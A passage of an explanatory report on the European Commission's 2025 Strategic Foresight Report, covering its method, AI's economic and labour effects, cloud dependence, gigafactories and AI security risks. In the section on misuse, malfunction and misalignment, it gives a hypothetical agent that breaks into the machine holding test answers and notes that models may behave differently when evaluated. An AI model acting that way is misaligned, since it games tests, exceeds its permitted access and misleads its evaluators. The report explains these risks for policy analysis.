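# The European Commission's 2025 Strategic Foresight Report "Resilience 2.0" and what it says about artificial intelligence

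## What the report is and how it was made

The European Commission's *2025 Strategic Foresight Report* is a sixteen-page policy paper on how the European Union should prepare for a turbulent world up to 2040. The Commission, the EU's executive arm, presented it on 9 September 2025 under the title "Resilience 2.0: Empowering the EU to thrive amid turbulence and uncertainty". Most of the report concerns security, trade, climate, population and democracy. It covers artificial intelligence in one full paragraph of the analysis, much of one of its eight recommendation areas, and scattered sentences elsewhere.

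Strategic foresight is the organised study of several possible futures to make better decisions now. Its practitioners look for early signs of change (horizon scanning), describe contrasting futures (scenarios) and check how a policy would fare in harsh or unexpected conditions (stress-testing). They do not try to predict which future will occur. When the Commission adopted the first report of the series in September 2020, it defined foresight as the discipline of "exploring, anticipating and shaping the future" using collective intelligence (EUbusiness, *First annual Strategic Foresight Report*, 2020).

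That first edition drew lessons from the Covid-19 pandemic. The next three dealt with the EU's ability to act independently (2021), the green and digital transitions (2022) and the social and economic side of sustainability (2023). The Commission skipped 2024, the year of the European elections, according to *Strategic Foresight Report 2025* (Damen, 2025), written for the European Parliament's research service. The reports are supposed to inform the Commission's yearly work programmes and its longer-term planning.

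The 2025 report is a Communication, a statement of the Commission's views that creates no legal duties. Its recommendations mostly begin "the EU should" or "the EU needs to", and the Commission attaches no budget or deadline to any of them. According to Damen, Parliament and the Council, which represents the national governments, do not typically take positions on such texts.

### What is in it, and where AI appears

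The Commission starts from a vision of the EU in 2040 with three elements: peace through European security, the values of democracy and human rights, and people's well-being. It does not address AI separately in this vision. The closest it comes is a clause in which it predicts that Europeans will "confidently use safe technologies that make their lives better".

The analysis then covers three worldwide developments: security has become a concern in every policy area, the rules-based international order is eroding, and climate change and the loss of nature have worsened. It next covers four challenges particular to the EU, which has to be competitive while depending less on outsiders, gain from new technologies while managing their risks, protect well-being as the population ages, and defend its democracies. The Commission discusses AI under the technology and democracy challenges, and again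 in a box on the political use of data from people's nervous systems.

Eight "key areas" of action make up the rest. AI turns up in three of them.

| Key area | Subject | Does the Commission name AI? |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | A global vision for the EU | No |
| 2 | Internal and external security | No |
| 3 | Technology and research | Yes: the most advanced models, computing sites, safety standards, "superintelligence" |
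| 4 | Economic resilience and labour-market upheavals | No |
| 5 | Sustainable and inclusive well-being | No |
| 6 | Education | Yes: generative AI, retraining, AI literacy |
| 7 | Democracy | Yes: algorithms that amplify disinformation |
| 8 | Demographic change and fairness between generations | No |

The chapters on security (area 2) and the economy (area 4) don't mention AI, which is odd because the Commission treats AI elsewhere as a matter of both security and jobs. In area 3, it asks the EU to prepare for the "profound shifts" that AI will cause and gives the labour market and the security landscape as examples.

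### From resilience to "resilience 2.0"

"Resilience 2.0" is less of a break with the Commission's earlier thinking than the name suggests. In 2020 the Commission already understood resilience as "bouncing forward", with the EU changing in a sustainable, fair and democratic way as it recovered, rather than absorbing a crisis and going back to how things were.

The 2025 report mostly adds earlier preparation to the 2020 concept of resilience. The Commission wants to move from a "mainly reactive approach" to one in which the EU anticipates events and prepares for several possible futures. Among the past successes it lists, member states bought vaccines jointly after the pandemic had begun and found other gas suppliers after the energy crisis had started. Both count as resilience in the 2020 sense. Under resilience 2.0, the contracts, stocks or alternative suppliers would have been in place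 beforehand.

The Commission had made the same diagnosis six months earlier. The *European Preparedness Union Strategy* (2025), which the Commission issued on 26 March with the EU's foreign-policy chief, called EU crisis management "mostly reactive" and partly blamed too little use of foresight and early warning. The strategy grew out of a report on civilian and military readiness by Sauli Niinistö, the former president of Finland. It is more practical than the foresight report, which looks further ahead and commits the Commission to much less. The strategy contains 30 key actions in seven areas, with an action plan annexed. The first area is foresight and anticipation, and its actions include an EU-wide assessment of risks and threats, a "crisis dashboard" for decision-makers, and a stronger joint intelligence unit by the end of 2025.

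### The inputs and the "foresight safari"

The European Commission describes how it made the report in a single footnote. It built on its recent strategies, the earlier foresight reports, and reports by three senior politicians: Enrico Letta on the single market, Mario Draghi on competitiveness, and Sauli Niinistö on preparedness. It also used the evidence cited in the text, replies to a public call for evidence, and the results of a participatory exercise among its staff. It consulted other EU institutions through the European Strategy and Policy Analysis System (ESPAS), in which they study long-term trends together, as well as the foresight network of the EU's agencies, think tanks, and member states. The Commission does not explain in the footnote what each source contributed or how the drafters weighed them against each other.

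The Joint Research Centre (JRC), the Commission's in-house science service, described the participative part of the process ten weeks after the report was published, in the EU Policy Lab's *Resilience in a shifting world* (2025). More than 50 people took part in a workshop and a series of consultations. They came from 34 Commission services and EU institutions, from member states and from outside organisations. The organisers borrowed from "post-normal science", an approach for questions on which the facts are uncertain and the decisions urgent. They called the exercise a "foresight safari" because participants sorted risks into three kinds of animal.

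They began with a prepared set of more than 50 risks and vulnerabilities. Each had to go into one of these groups:

- A black swan is an unpredictable, exceptional and disruptive event. Bioterrorism is one of the JRC's cases. Governments have few past attacks from which to estimate the odds, and a single successful one could overwhelm hospitals within days. Swans can also be welcome: the JRC mentions a "brain gain", a sudden inflow of talent to Europe.
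- A black elephant is a well-known problem that people often ignore. Among the JRC's elephants are the demographic trends that shape the labour market. The Commission expects the EU to have 17 million fewer people of working age in 2040 than in 2023. Nearly all the workers of 2040 have already been born, so the decline will surprise nobody, and that makes it easy to put off.
- A black jellyfish is something that looks harmless in isolation and may suddenly escalate. The JRC explains it with vaccine sceptics. A few who refuse a vaccine do not endanger public health, because the people around them are immune. As their number grows the protection fails, and illnesses that had seemed extinct come back.

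In the second step, participants considered what lay behind the risks. Their answers included social polarisation, persistent inequality, the erosion of democracy and technical innovation "racing ahead of regulation". In the third step, they looked for leverage points, where action could slow the growth of many vulnerabilities at once. Their suggestions included education, critical thinking, inclusive governance, ethical regulation of technology and a new narrative for the EU.

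Sorting risks like this seems a sensible way to get officials from 34 services to discuss the same dangers. As analysis, it is weak in the swan category, because an event that participants can pick from a prepared list is not strictly unpredictable. In practice the category must have held events they thought unlikely. Putting a risk in the jellyfish group also falls short of building a scenario, which would require working out how the risk would escalate, how fast, and which policies would fail first.

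The JRC does not mention AI in its account. The closest item is "the proliferation of disruptive technologies", which the participants classed as a jellyfish. They also classed the rise of extreme ideologies amplified by social media as a jellyfish, and data security and growing dependence on digital technology as an elephant. Bioterrorism is also related, since the Commission's own paragraph on AI lists advanced bioweapons among the capabilities that the technology could make available to more people. The JRC names only fourteen of the 50-odd risks, so AI may well have been among the others. If it was, there is no public record of how the participants classed it. The classification would have mattered because an elephant calls for action on what people already know, while a jellyfish calls for close monitoring.

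### The missing JRC study

The JRC's Competence Centre on Foresight helps to design and run the process behind each report. For the 2021, 2022 and 2023 editions, it also published a long "Science for Policy" report describing the approach and the main findings. Its *Strategic Foresight Reports* page states that the 2025 edition has no such companion, but gives no reason.

The 2022 and 2023 reports had fuller studies behind them than the 2025 report, which has only the footnote and a short article about animals. For 2022, the JRC researchers reviewed the literature and worked with over 200 participants from universities, civil society, public administration and industry. They used back-casting, which meant taking the goals of the European Green Deal as given and working backwards to identify what would have to happen to reach them and what could go wrong. They arrived at 14 requirements for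 a successful green and digital transition. For 2023, participants in another exercise produced four scenarios for a climate-neutral EU in 2050 and worked out a transition path for each. The JRC published the scenarios and paths so that other policymakers could use them in their own exercises. This also meant that readers who disagreed with the 2023 report could look in the scenarios for the assumption at fault.

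The JRC had already published a survey of generative AI in June 2025, the *Generative AI Outlook Report*, which covers the technology and its effects on the economy, society and EU policy. The Commission does not cite it, although it cites other work by its own services, including a study of new technologies and internal security. Its main paragraph on AI instead cites the World Health Organization, the International Energy Agency, a think tank, and an essay by Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic. Using outside sources is reasonable, but the JRC survey could have supplied common evidence for claims that the Commission makes in half a sentence each.

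### What one think tank asked for on AI

The Centre for Future Generations, the think tank in those footnotes, had also answered the Commission's call for evidence, which opened on 19 February 2025. *CFG’s response to the European Commission’s call for evidence* covers AI, biotechnology, neurotechnology and climate interventions. Its requests on AI are specific enough to compare with the final text.

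Its largest request was for a "CERN for AI", a pan-European research institution modelled on the particle-physics laboratory near Geneva, to advance the technology and safeguard its responsible development. The Commission did not take this up. It wants "strategic autonomy" in AI research, infrastructure and foundation models, and it praises AI gigafactories, very large computing sites for training and running advanced models, as the way to get there. A gigafactory provides computing power but does not by itself bring together researchers with a public mission, which was the point of the proposal.

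The Centre suggested that the AI Office, the Commission department that oversees general-purpose AI models, could become the blueprint for a future EU digital enforcement agency. It also urged the EU to refine laws such as the 2024 AI Act rather than abandon them under geopolitical pressure. The Commission's text mentions "robust institutional oversight" and criticises fragmented technology governance, but it doesn't propose an agency or mention the AI Act. The only AI governance instrument it names is the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, a voluntary code from July 2025 that shows developers how to meet their duties under the Act. The Commission calls the code a "de facto standard" for the safety of advanced models.

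The remaining requests concerned foresight itself. The Centre for Future Generations wanted the Commission to put probabilities on uncertain developments, so that officials could compare them and later check who had been right. It also asked for early-warning systems, with AI's economic effects as its example. It noted that economists who advised the G7 disagreed about AI's effect on growth by factors of 10 or 100, and argued that governments should therefore watch the indicators closely and devote a disproportionate share of their foresight effort to extreme outcomes. The Commission endorses early warning in general terms, but its report proposes no indicators for AI and contains no probabilities.

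The Commission adopted the think tank's general direction. It accepts that AI could disrupt labour markets, citing the Centre's work, and that the most advanced models carry systemic risks. It also covers neural data and solar geoengineering, two of the Centre's main themes, but credits its boxes on these topics to horizon scanning led by ESPAS, so it is unclear how much the Centre's response influenced their inclusion. The Commission left out the proposals that would have required a new institution or a specific figure.

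### Criticism of the method

Both main critics work inside the EU system. Damen observed that the eight areas of action echo the political guidelines of the second von der Leyen Commission and the strategic agenda of the EU's national leaders, and that they resemble "a political agenda or a set of intentions" more than the result of a foresight exercise. The remark concerns only the recommendations, and some overlap is natural when the Commission writes about its own policy. Still, it is fair to ask what a study of the next fifteen years changed if it arrived at the programme the Commission already had.

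The European Economic and Social Committee, which represents employers, trade unions and civil society in EU lawmaking, went into more detail. It adopted its opinion on 18 March 2026 by 184 votes to 0, with 3 abstentions. The opinion, *Strategic Foresight Report 2025* (2026), welcomes the Commission's report but finds it "too close to existing political trajectories". The Committee's central argument is that a megatrend such as an ageing population is an extrapolation of something already under way, so an analysis that consists mainly of megatrends will miss developments that depart from current trends.

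The Committee asked for three remedies. First, the Commission should present a small set of divergent scenarios, for example one optimistic, one pessimistic and one highly disruptive. Second, it should test its proposals against them, to see whether a goal like technology sovereignty (the ability to make or choose critical technologies without depending on a few foreign suppliers) would still be achievable after improbable shocks such as the emergence of a "tech titan". Third, it should document how it identified and challenged its assumptions, which tools it used to study how trends interact, and how it built its scenarios and tested policies in them. Among other things, the Committee also complained that the Commission does not admit Europe's lag in some technologies and that nobody has tested whether the EU's own administration could absorb AI. The Committee has an interest in the matter,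 since it asks in its opinion for a permanent channel into the Commission's foresight work, but anyone can check its objections to the method against the text.

The Commission ends its main paragraph on AI by calling for "urgent reflection on various scenarios, including the extremes", but it offers no scenario for AI. The closest it comes is a box on neural data, which briefly sketches one possibility. Elsewhere the Commission recommends "stress-testing" EU policies, but it doesn't stress-test any of its own proposals. Even two scenarios would have helped. If AI raises productivity modestly, the large-scale retraining that the Commission proposes may be enough. If growth and job losses are at the upper end of the range that the Centre for Future Generations described, there may be too few jobs to retrain people for, and the Commission would need to recommend something in addition to retraining.

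The Commission had already answered this criticism in the report itself, calling the 2025 edition "transitional", the first under a new mandate, and promising that from 2026 the reports will be based on a full foresight process that explores alternative futures. That is a reasonable explanation for the late start but a weaker one for the lack of scenarios, because the JRC had already built scenarios for the 2021 and 2023 editions. The Commission has also published a formal follow-up to the Committee's opinion, available alongside the opinion on the EESC's *Strategic Foresight Report 2025* page.

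The scenarios the Commission promised are still to come and now depend on the 2026 report. The Commission took evidence for that report from 11 December 2025 to 22 January 2026, so the call for evidence had closed almost two months before the Committee voted. Europalov's *Strategisk fremsynsrapport 2026 for EUs politikkutvikling*, an entry on a Norwegian site that follows EU legislation, reproduces the Commission's outline. The report's subject is how the EU can shape its long-term role in the world, and the Commission promises a "fresh and comprehensive foresight analysis" of the geopolitical side of that question. The outline does not mention AI. The Commission does not appear to have adopted the report by early December 2026, which is later in the year than the 2020, 2022 and 2025 editions came out.

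## How the report treats AI in the economy and at work

The report makes its economic case for AI in little more than one long sentence. The European Commission calls AI a general-purpose technology, meaning one that, like electricity, has uses across most of the economy. It says AI is advancing scientific discovery, for example in new materials, and could change manufacturing, health care and the management of energy supplies. It also mentions "potential productivity increases as well as labour-market disruption".

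The Commission cites the World Health Organization's *Artificial Intelligence for Health* (2024) for its claims about health care and the International Energy Agency's *Energy and AI* (2025) for those about energy. For both productivity and jobs, it cites a single paper by the Centre for Future Generations (CFG), the think tank that had also answered the call for evidence. The claims about materials and manufacturing have no footnote. The Commission doesn't estimate how much productivity might rise or how many jobs might be lost. The CFG paper is about jobs and contains no estimate of the productivity gain either.

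### Dependence on three cloud companies

The Commission writes that three US companies, Amazon Web Services, Microsoft and Google, control around 70% of the EU's cloud infrastructure, the computing power and storage that customers rent over the internet. It warns that this kind of dependence on foreign technology exposes the EU to service disruptions, espionage and economic coercion. This matters for AI because most businesses cannot afford the computing power behind large models and use them through a cloud provider.

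The footnote cites BDO's *European IaaS/PaaS Market* (2024), a market study that the accounting firm's Dutch mergers team wrote for technology entrepreneurs. BDO takes its figure for the three companies' share, 72%, from the market-research firm Synergy Research Group. The data are for the second quarter of 2022, so they were three years old when the Commission used them. They measure the companies' share of cloud revenue, which is narrower than control of infrastructure. They cover Europe, including Britain, rather than only the EU, and leave out software sold over the internet.

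The figure nevertheless matches industry data. Synergy Research Group's *European Cloud Providers’ Local Market Share Now Holds Steady at 15%* (July 2025) gives 70%, and Copenhagen Economics' *Cloud sector Brief* (2026) repeats about the same share from Synergy's data. European providers more than tripled their revenue in the region between 2017 and 2024, but the market grew sixfold. Their share fell from 29% in 2017 to 15% in 2022 and has stayed there. John Dinsdale, a chief analyst at Synergy, attributes this to the scale of US providers' investment in Europe, some €10 billion every quarter, which he calls "an impossible hill to climb" for any challenger.

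### The EU's model of innovation and its weak points

The Commission begins its answer to this dependence by contrasting the EU's "values-based" model with the United States, which leaves innovation to the market, and China, which directs it through the state. It cites Anu Bradford's *Digital Empires* (2023) for this contrast. Under the EU model, personal and industrial data should be available for productive use on clear ethical conditions, and regulation prevents unchecked access to data about Europeans.

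The European Commission concedes that the model can hinder innovation and keep new firms out of the market, and that it has problems with funding and deployment. European entrepreneurs often depend on bank loans and have less access to equity, where an investor takes a share of the company instead of a promise of repayment. This is a problem for young AI companies with unproven products, which have little to offer a bank as security. The Commission adds that governance of technology is split between the EU and its member states.

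The European Economic and Social Committee (2026) objects that the report does not explicitly acknowledge that the EU is falling behind its competitors in some areas of technology, or explore the consequences. It also finds that the Commission discusses the risks of new technologies but does not adequately address the risk of failing to develop and scale them. The Committee accepts that pointing out a lag may not be the job of a foresight report, but it wants such a report to set out specific ways to close the gap.

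The Committee has a good case, because the Commission names causes of the EU's weakness but doesn't compare its AI research, models or investment with anyone else's. A reader therefore can't tell whether the gap is small or very large. The cloud figure comes closest to such a comparison, but it appears in a passage about dependence on foreign services. The effects of failing to scale are harder to quantify, but a scenario could have addressed them. The Committee also asks whether some EU rules, and even the simplification meant to fix them, put European companies at a disadvantage and push innovation abroad. The Commission recommends simplification without addressing that question.

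### What the Commission recommends

Most of the recommendations on AI are in area 3, on technology and research. The aim is strategic autonomy in AI research, infrastructure and foundation models, the large general models that other companies build their products on. The European Commission reasons that the EU can embed its values in technology only if it can influence how systems are built and "what goals they optimise for". It therefore wants financial support, coordination with member states and simpler rules for strategic projects, such as secure data centres and the most advanced European models. It also suggests public-private partnerships for AI in public services and health, modelled on the EU's IRIS² satellite network.

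To strengthen technology sovereignty, the Commission would focus on industries that will matter in the future and check how EU and national policies affect autonomy. It admits that such measures may bring upfront costs and reduce efficiency in the short term. If the best AI system on offer is American, a manufacturer that buys it to raise productivity now deepens the dependence that the Commission wants to reduce. The Commission says that policymakers should identify and manage such trade-offs, but it doesn't say which goal should take priority.

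In area 4, on the economy, "Resilience 2.0" asks the EU to prepare for "expected labour market disturbances and reconfigurations". It attributes these to geopolitics, the green and technological transformations, demography and the changing nature of jobs, so AI is at most one unnamed cause among several. Area 6, on education, contains the practical proposals, which are to invest in large-scale retraining, teach citizens AI literacy, increase the number of science and engineering graduates, and provide schooling that prepares people to change occupation several times in their lives. The Commission says retraining and AI literacy would reduce inequality and ensure that the benefits of AI are widely shared.

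### The jobs claim, from the think tank to the recommendations

The evidence for these proposals comes from CFG's paper *Preparing for AI labour shocks should be a resilience priority for Europe*. In it, CFG refers to the "upcoming" foresight report and asks the Commission to include a particular analysis. The present version cites a news article of 23 July 2025, so CFG finished it less than seven weeks before the report came out. The Commission's only source on jobs was therefore written to influence the Commission. The paper may still be right, and it is more careful than its title suggests, but a second source with a different starting point would have helped.

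CFG argues that severe disruption is plausible enough to justify contingency planning, though it does not predict mass unemployment. The EU already plans this way for interrupted energy supplies and pandemics, without knowing that they will occur. The argument depends on three conditions: AI must be able to do the work, employers must have begun to use it in place of people, and computing power must be plentiful and cheap enough for this to spread. Progress on one speeds up the others, since better models attract more users, and more users justify more investment in data centres, which lowers the cost of computing.

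The estimates that CFG collects vary widely. The economist Daron Acemoglu thinks AI can automate only 5% of jobs. The consultancy McKinsey projects that by 2030 AI could automate activities that take up to 30% of working hours in the United States. Two economists at the bank ING, using International Monetary Fund research, estimate that 50.2 million Europeans, 32% of the working population, are at risk of being replaced in their current roles. These estimates measure different things (jobs, hours and people at risk), so the true disagreement may be smaller or larger than it looks. None is a forecast of net job losses, because AI may also create work.

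CFG's evidence that displacement has begun comes mostly from individual companies. IBM paused hiring for thousands of back-office jobs that it thought AI could fill, and TikTok's content moderators in Germany went on strike over being replaced by AI. But EU unemployment fell from 6.0% to 5.8% in the year to 2025, and youth unemployment fell too. CFG replies that aggregate statistics lag behind changes inside firms. That is plausible, but if so, the 2025 statistics could not have confirmed or refuted its claim.

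CFG mainly asked the Commission to stress-test five areas of policy against a scenario in which half of all knowledge work becomes automatable within three to five years, rather than the commonly assumed 20 to 25. The table lists CFG's questions beside the nearest recommendation in the report.

| Question for the stress test | Nearest recommendation |
|---|---|
| Can unemployment benefits and retraining cope if finance, administration and professional services shed workers together? | Large-scale retraining (area 6); "renewed welfare policies", with no mention of AI (area 5) |
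| How quickly can education adapt when whole degrees lose their value to employers? | Lifelong learning and easier movement between education, training and work (area 6) |
| Will tax revenue hold up if productivity surges and employment falls? | A shift of taxes from labour to environmental and other external costs, as part of the clean transition (area 5) |
| What would prevent political instability if the gains go mainly to owners of capital? | Sharing the benefits of AI through retraining and AI literacy (area 6) |
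| Can Europe compete if the gains go to whoever builds AI infrastructure most cheaply and at the largest scale? | Strategic autonomy in AI, including gigafactories (area 3) |

The Commission took up the subject of CFG's scenario but left out its 50% assumption and three-to-five-year horizon, which makes it hard to judge whether the Commission's remedies are large enough. Three to five years is about the length of a university degree, so the labour market could change greatly while a student is completing a course. Curriculum reform would come too late for that student, and most of the help would have to come from benefits and short courses. The tax shift would help in CFG's scenario, since a government that relies less on taxing wages loses less revenue when employment falls, but the Commission proposes it for other reasons.

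How AI would interact with the ageing of the population also depends on how quickly it displaces workers. The projected loss of 17 million people of working age by 2040 equals about a third of ING's 50.2 million. If AI displaced 17 million workers gradually over fifteen years, it might largely fill a shortage. If it displaced the same number within five years, millions would be out of work well before the shortage had fully developed. In area 4 the Commission lists both technology and demography as causes of upheaval, but it doesn't discuss how one might offset or worsen the other.

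European institutions may slow the process. A University of Antwerp researcher quoted in The Parliament Magazine's *Can Europe's social model survive AI?* points out that hiring and firing take much longer in Europe than in the United States, and that welfare states and trade unions can soften such a crisis. This is a reason to expect a slower shock than in CFG's scenario, at least for people who already have permanent jobs. Young people whom companies don't hire are less protected.

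### What the EU had already begun

Some of the report's recommendations were already policy. In September 2025 it called AI gigafactories, the Commission's own project, a "promising" approach. Commission President Ursula von der Leyen had announced in February that the EU would mobilise €20 billion for them, according to the European Commission's *AI Gigafactories* page. The AI Continent Action Plan, which covers AI infrastructure, skills and adoption, followed in April. By 20 June, companies and other organisations had submitted 76 expressions of interest covering 60 sites in 16 member states, according to the European Commission's *Overwhelming response as 76 respondents express interest in the European AI Gigafactories* (2025).

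### What has happened since

The European Commission's *Apply AI Strategy* (2025) came out on 8 October 2025, a month after the foresight report. The Commission had consulted the public and met with industry in the preceding months, so the foresight report is unlikely to have prompted the strategy. The Commission is putting about €1 billion from existing programmes into the use of AI in particular sectors. In health care, it plans screening centres that use AI to detect cancer and heart disease early. In manufacturing, it will fund projects that bring AI tools from the laboratory to the factory. It encourages companies and public bodies to adopt an "AI first policy", which means considering AI whenever they have a problem to solve. It also encourages them to build on European products.

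The strategy is stronger on evidence than the foresight report. It gives a baseline for AI use, which stands at 13.5% of EU businesses and 12.6% of small and medium-sized ones. Its first footnote cites the Joint Research Centre's survey of generative AI, which the foresight report omitted. The strategy also announces an AI Observatory to develop indicators and monitor AI's impact, which comes close to the early warning on economic effects that CFG had requested.

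The gigafactories have moved more slowly. EuroHPC JU, the EU's joint supercomputing body, gave "February 2026 or later" as the date for the official call in its *FAQs AI Gigafactories*. The legal basis, Regulation 2026/150, came at the beginning of 2026, and EuroHPC JU launched the call on 30 July. According to *The EuroHPC Joint Undertaking launches the AI Gigafactories Call* (EuroHPC JU, 2026), the call provides for up to seven sites, with selection in early 2027 and operations beginning within 18 months. Haeck (2026) reported in *EU launches €30B push to build 7 massive AI data centers* that Germany, Greece, Portugal, Italy and Spain are backing plans for the largest ones.

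Bids were originally due on 12 November 2026. EuroHPC JU's *Call for tenders for the selection of Artificial Intelligence Gigafactory Consortia* (2026) now sets the deadline at 3 December for the three larger sites and 4 February 2027 for the four smaller ones, because some governments needed more time to commit national funds. That leaves little time to select the smaller sites in early 2027. Even on the original schedule, the first gigafactories might not open until the second half of 2028, three years after the foresight report.

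Most of the money is also uncertain. The headline sum is €30 billion, of which the EU and member states would provide up to €10 billion, mainly by buying computing time in advance, and private investors the rest. Digital Skills and Jobs Platform's *EU AI Gigafactories call open until 12 November* (2026) gives the maximum EU contribution per site:

| | Smaller sites (up to 4) | Larger sites (up to 3) | EU total |
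|---|---|---|---|
| Phase one, per site | €100 million | €200 million | €1 billion |
| Phase two, per site | €400 million | €800 million | €4 billion |

Open Future, a think tank that works on digital policy, reports in *The EU has launched a call for tenders for AI Gigafactories* (2026) that only the first €1 billion is firm. The other €4 billion depends on the EU's next long-term budget, which starts in 2028 and which member states have not yet agreed on. The whole €30 billion equals about nine months of US cloud providers' investment in Europe, at the rate Synergy reported.

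It is also debatable how much sovereignty the sites would provide. They would be in Europe and give European companies somewhere to train models, which partly addresses the worry about coercion. But the Commission has signed letters of intent with three American companies, AMD, NVIDIA and Qualcomm, so that the operators can obtain processors. Open Future's *The shaky sovereignty bet behind the EU’s AI Gigafactories* (2026) is skeptical, as its title shows. The gigafactories would reduce dependence on cloud companies but leave dependence on chip designers largely unchanged.

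The European Commission's *Commission work programme 2027* (2026), adopted on 4 November 2026, takes the sector approach further. In it, the Commission promises a blueprint for industrial AI in health, transport, agri-food, advanced manufacturing, and defence and space. It also promises to strengthen Europe's position at each layer of the technology, from chips to data and computing power, and to support investment with new funding instruments, "in particular equity". These instruments and a planned reform of venture-capital rules address the reliance on bank loans identified in the foresight report.

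On work, policy researchers are still asking for much of what CFG wanted in 2025. Coakley (2026), writing for the Carnegie Endowment in February, called for a transition policy for workers with dedicated funding in Europe's fiscal framework, and warned that technological progress could otherwise deepen social and political strain. The European Policy Centre's *Fostering AI resilience in the EU labour market* (2026) reports that around a third of people in the EU used generative AI in 2025. That figure counts individuals and includes private use, so it isn't comparable with the 13.5% figure for businesses, but it suggests that many Europeans started using the tools before their employers did. The Parliament Magazine describes a "dearth of concrete data" on how AI will change European employment, which has led more researchers to work with fictional scenarios.

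## How the report treats AI as a security risk

The foresight report makes its security case about AI in a single sentence, as it does its economic case. The European Commission writes that AI "can be seen as a force multiplier" because it provides knowledge and capabilities that only governments or experts used to have. It gives four examples: critical infrastructure, advanced bioweapons, cyber capabilities and autonomous surveillance. The first presumably means attacks on infrastructure.

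States have had biological weapons and hackers for decades. The worry is that small groups could now acquire similar capabilities without years of training or a state's budget. Police and intelligence services would then have far more people to watch. The Commission cites one source as evidence that this is happening.

### Amodei's essay

The source is *Machines of Loving Grace*, a 2024 essay by Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic. It describes what the world might look like "if everything goes right" with AI, covering physical health, mental health, poverty, peace and governance, and work. Amodei says he and his company usually talk about risks, but this essay is about the benefits. He doesn't argue in it that AI will put bioweapons or cyberattacks within reach of people who lack them now.

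He sees surveillance as a danger, but his concern is nearly the opposite of the Commission's. He expects AI to allow "much better propaganda and surveillance", and counts both among the tools of autocrats, so he is concerned about governments gaining power over citizens. When he writes about individuals gaining power, he approves. He imagines an AI that coaches dissidents in the methods of Srđa Popović, who helped topple the Milošević government in Serbia.

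A reader could infer a bioweapons risk from Amodei's guess about future AI systems, whereas the Commission writes about AI in the present tense. Amodei imagines AI as a "virtual biologist" that designs experiments and runs them by controlling laboratory robots or telling people what to do. He guesses that it could achieve 50 to 100 years of biological progress in 5 to 10 years. A system that good at finding cures would presumably be good at designing pathogens too.

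The footnote therefore doesn't support the sentence, though the sentence may still be true. Amodei published a sequel about the dangers in January 2026, four months after the foresight report came out, so the report couldn't have cited it. According to Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026), he worries that governments, technology companies and the public are vastly underestimating what could go wrong. The Commission cites no "human uplift" studies, which would provide more direct evidence because they compare how well people manage a task with and without an AI model's help.

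### What the JRC found about AI and crime

The Commission's footnotes already included a more relevant study by Joint Research Centre (JRC) researchers. *Emerging risks and opportunities for EU internal security stemming from new technologies* (Favino, Conte and colleagues, 2025) looked at how technology could change crime and policing by 2030, but the Commission cites it only on the smuggling of raw materials by criminal organisations.

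After a horizon scan, the researchers ran a Delphi survey, a structured way of collecting expert judgement, with 63 participants. The experts picked 15 technologies, from a list of 79, that could have a huge impact by 2030. Two of these, "AI-powered security" and "edge AI", are forms of AI. Edge AI runs on a device such as a camera instead of in a distant data centre. The list also includes smuggling with drones, the use of machine learning to detect phishing, and social media for radicalisation. When the researchers mapped the links between the technologies and the signals from their scan, the two AI entries were the most central, and AI influenced nine of the technologies.

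Favino and colleagues conclude that AI could be a "leverage point for systemic change" for both police and criminals. Police could detect threats in real time and respond faster, while criminals would have new means of attack. They advise police forces to build up their data analysis, invest in secure technology and train for the change.

This supports a modest version of the force-multiplier claim, in which AI helps both criminals and the people trying to catch them. The net effect would depend on who adopts it faster, which the Commission doesn't discuss. The study is also weak evidence of how much harm to expect. Bioweapons are not among the 15, and AI's central place in the network means that it is connected to many other technologies, not that it is the most dangerous of them.

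### Misuse, malfunction and misalignment

The main recommendation on AI safety is in area 3, on technology. The European Commission wants the EU to lead in safe AI by assessing and mitigating "systemic risks of misuse, malfunction or misalignment" of the most advanced models. It defines none of the three terms, but their usual meanings are clear enough:

- Misuse is when a person uses a working model to do harm. For example, someone with no training in microbiology asks a chatbot how to grow a dangerous bacterium and gets usable instructions.
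- Malfunction is when a model fails at its task. A hospital has it summarise patient records, it leaves out an allergy, and a doctor prescribes the wrong drug.
- Misalignment is when a model pursues goals or behaves in ways that its developers did not intend. An agent (a model that carries out tasks on a computer by itself) has to score well on a test, so it breaks into the machine that holds the answers.

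Misuse, malfunction and misalignment need different remedies. A developer can reduce misuse by training the model to refuse dangerous requests and by vetting users, and can find many malfunctions through ordinary testing. Misalignment is harder to test for because a model may detect that it is being evaluated and behave differently. It can also be difficult to distinguish from malfunction, because in both cases an observer sees only that the model did the wrong thing.

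The Commission's wording suggests that the EU itself would do the assessing, which under the AI Act is mostly the developer's job. In area 2, on security, the Commission addresses those who would have to respond if an assessment were wrong, such as local civil organisations, industry and the armed forces. It asks for faster decisions in a crisis and better foresight on civil security, borders and disasters. But area 2 does not mention AI, so the Commission does not tell these groups to prepare for an attack that uses it.

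### The one mention of superintelligence

Superintelligence usually means AI that is much more capable than people in nearly every field. Resilience 2.0 uses the word once, without a definition or footnote, in a list of "new controversial technologies" that also includes human augmentation, advanced ocean exploration and solar radiation modification (reflecting sunlight back into space to cool the planet). The European Commission wants "responsible and precautionary approaches" to all of them, and global governance structures to deal with their risks, their benefits and how these are distributed.

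Grouping superintelligence with solar radiation modification makes some sense, because one country or company could pursue either alone and everyone else would live with the results. But solar radiation modification is a specific activity. If governments agreed not to spray aerosols into the stratosphere, it would be fairly clear what they had agreed to. Superintelligence is a level of ability, and developers may reach it by improving the same kind of advanced model that the Commission wants Europe to build. A precautionary policy would need to distinguish the models Europe should build from those nobody should build yet, which the Commission doesn't do. It also leaves open whether precaution means a ban, a pause or more testing, and which countries would have to take part.

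The report's footnotes cite a 2024 essay by Dario Amodei that could have helped the Commission assess AI as a security risk. Amodei describes "powerful AI" as a "country of geniuses in a datacenter" and thought it could arrive as early as 2026. However, his strategy is hard to reconcile with the Commission's. He wants a coalition of democracies to get ahead, partly by keeping chips from its adversaries, and then offer other countries a share of the benefits if they support it, whereas the Commission wants global collaboration from the start.

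### How the Code of Practice works

The recommendation on misuse, malfunction and misalignment gets its practical content from the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice. The relevant part is the safety and security chapter, by Samwald, Bengio and colleagues (2025), in *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models*. It applies only to models with "systemic risk", meaning roughly the most capable ones. The AI Act presumes that a model belongs to this group if its training took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. A developer that signs the chapter commits to the following steps:

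1. It writes a framework that explains how it will manage risk, including when it will test its models and what level of risk it would accept. It also estimates when it will have a model that passes the highest risk tier its models have reached so far. The AI Office gets an unredacted copy.
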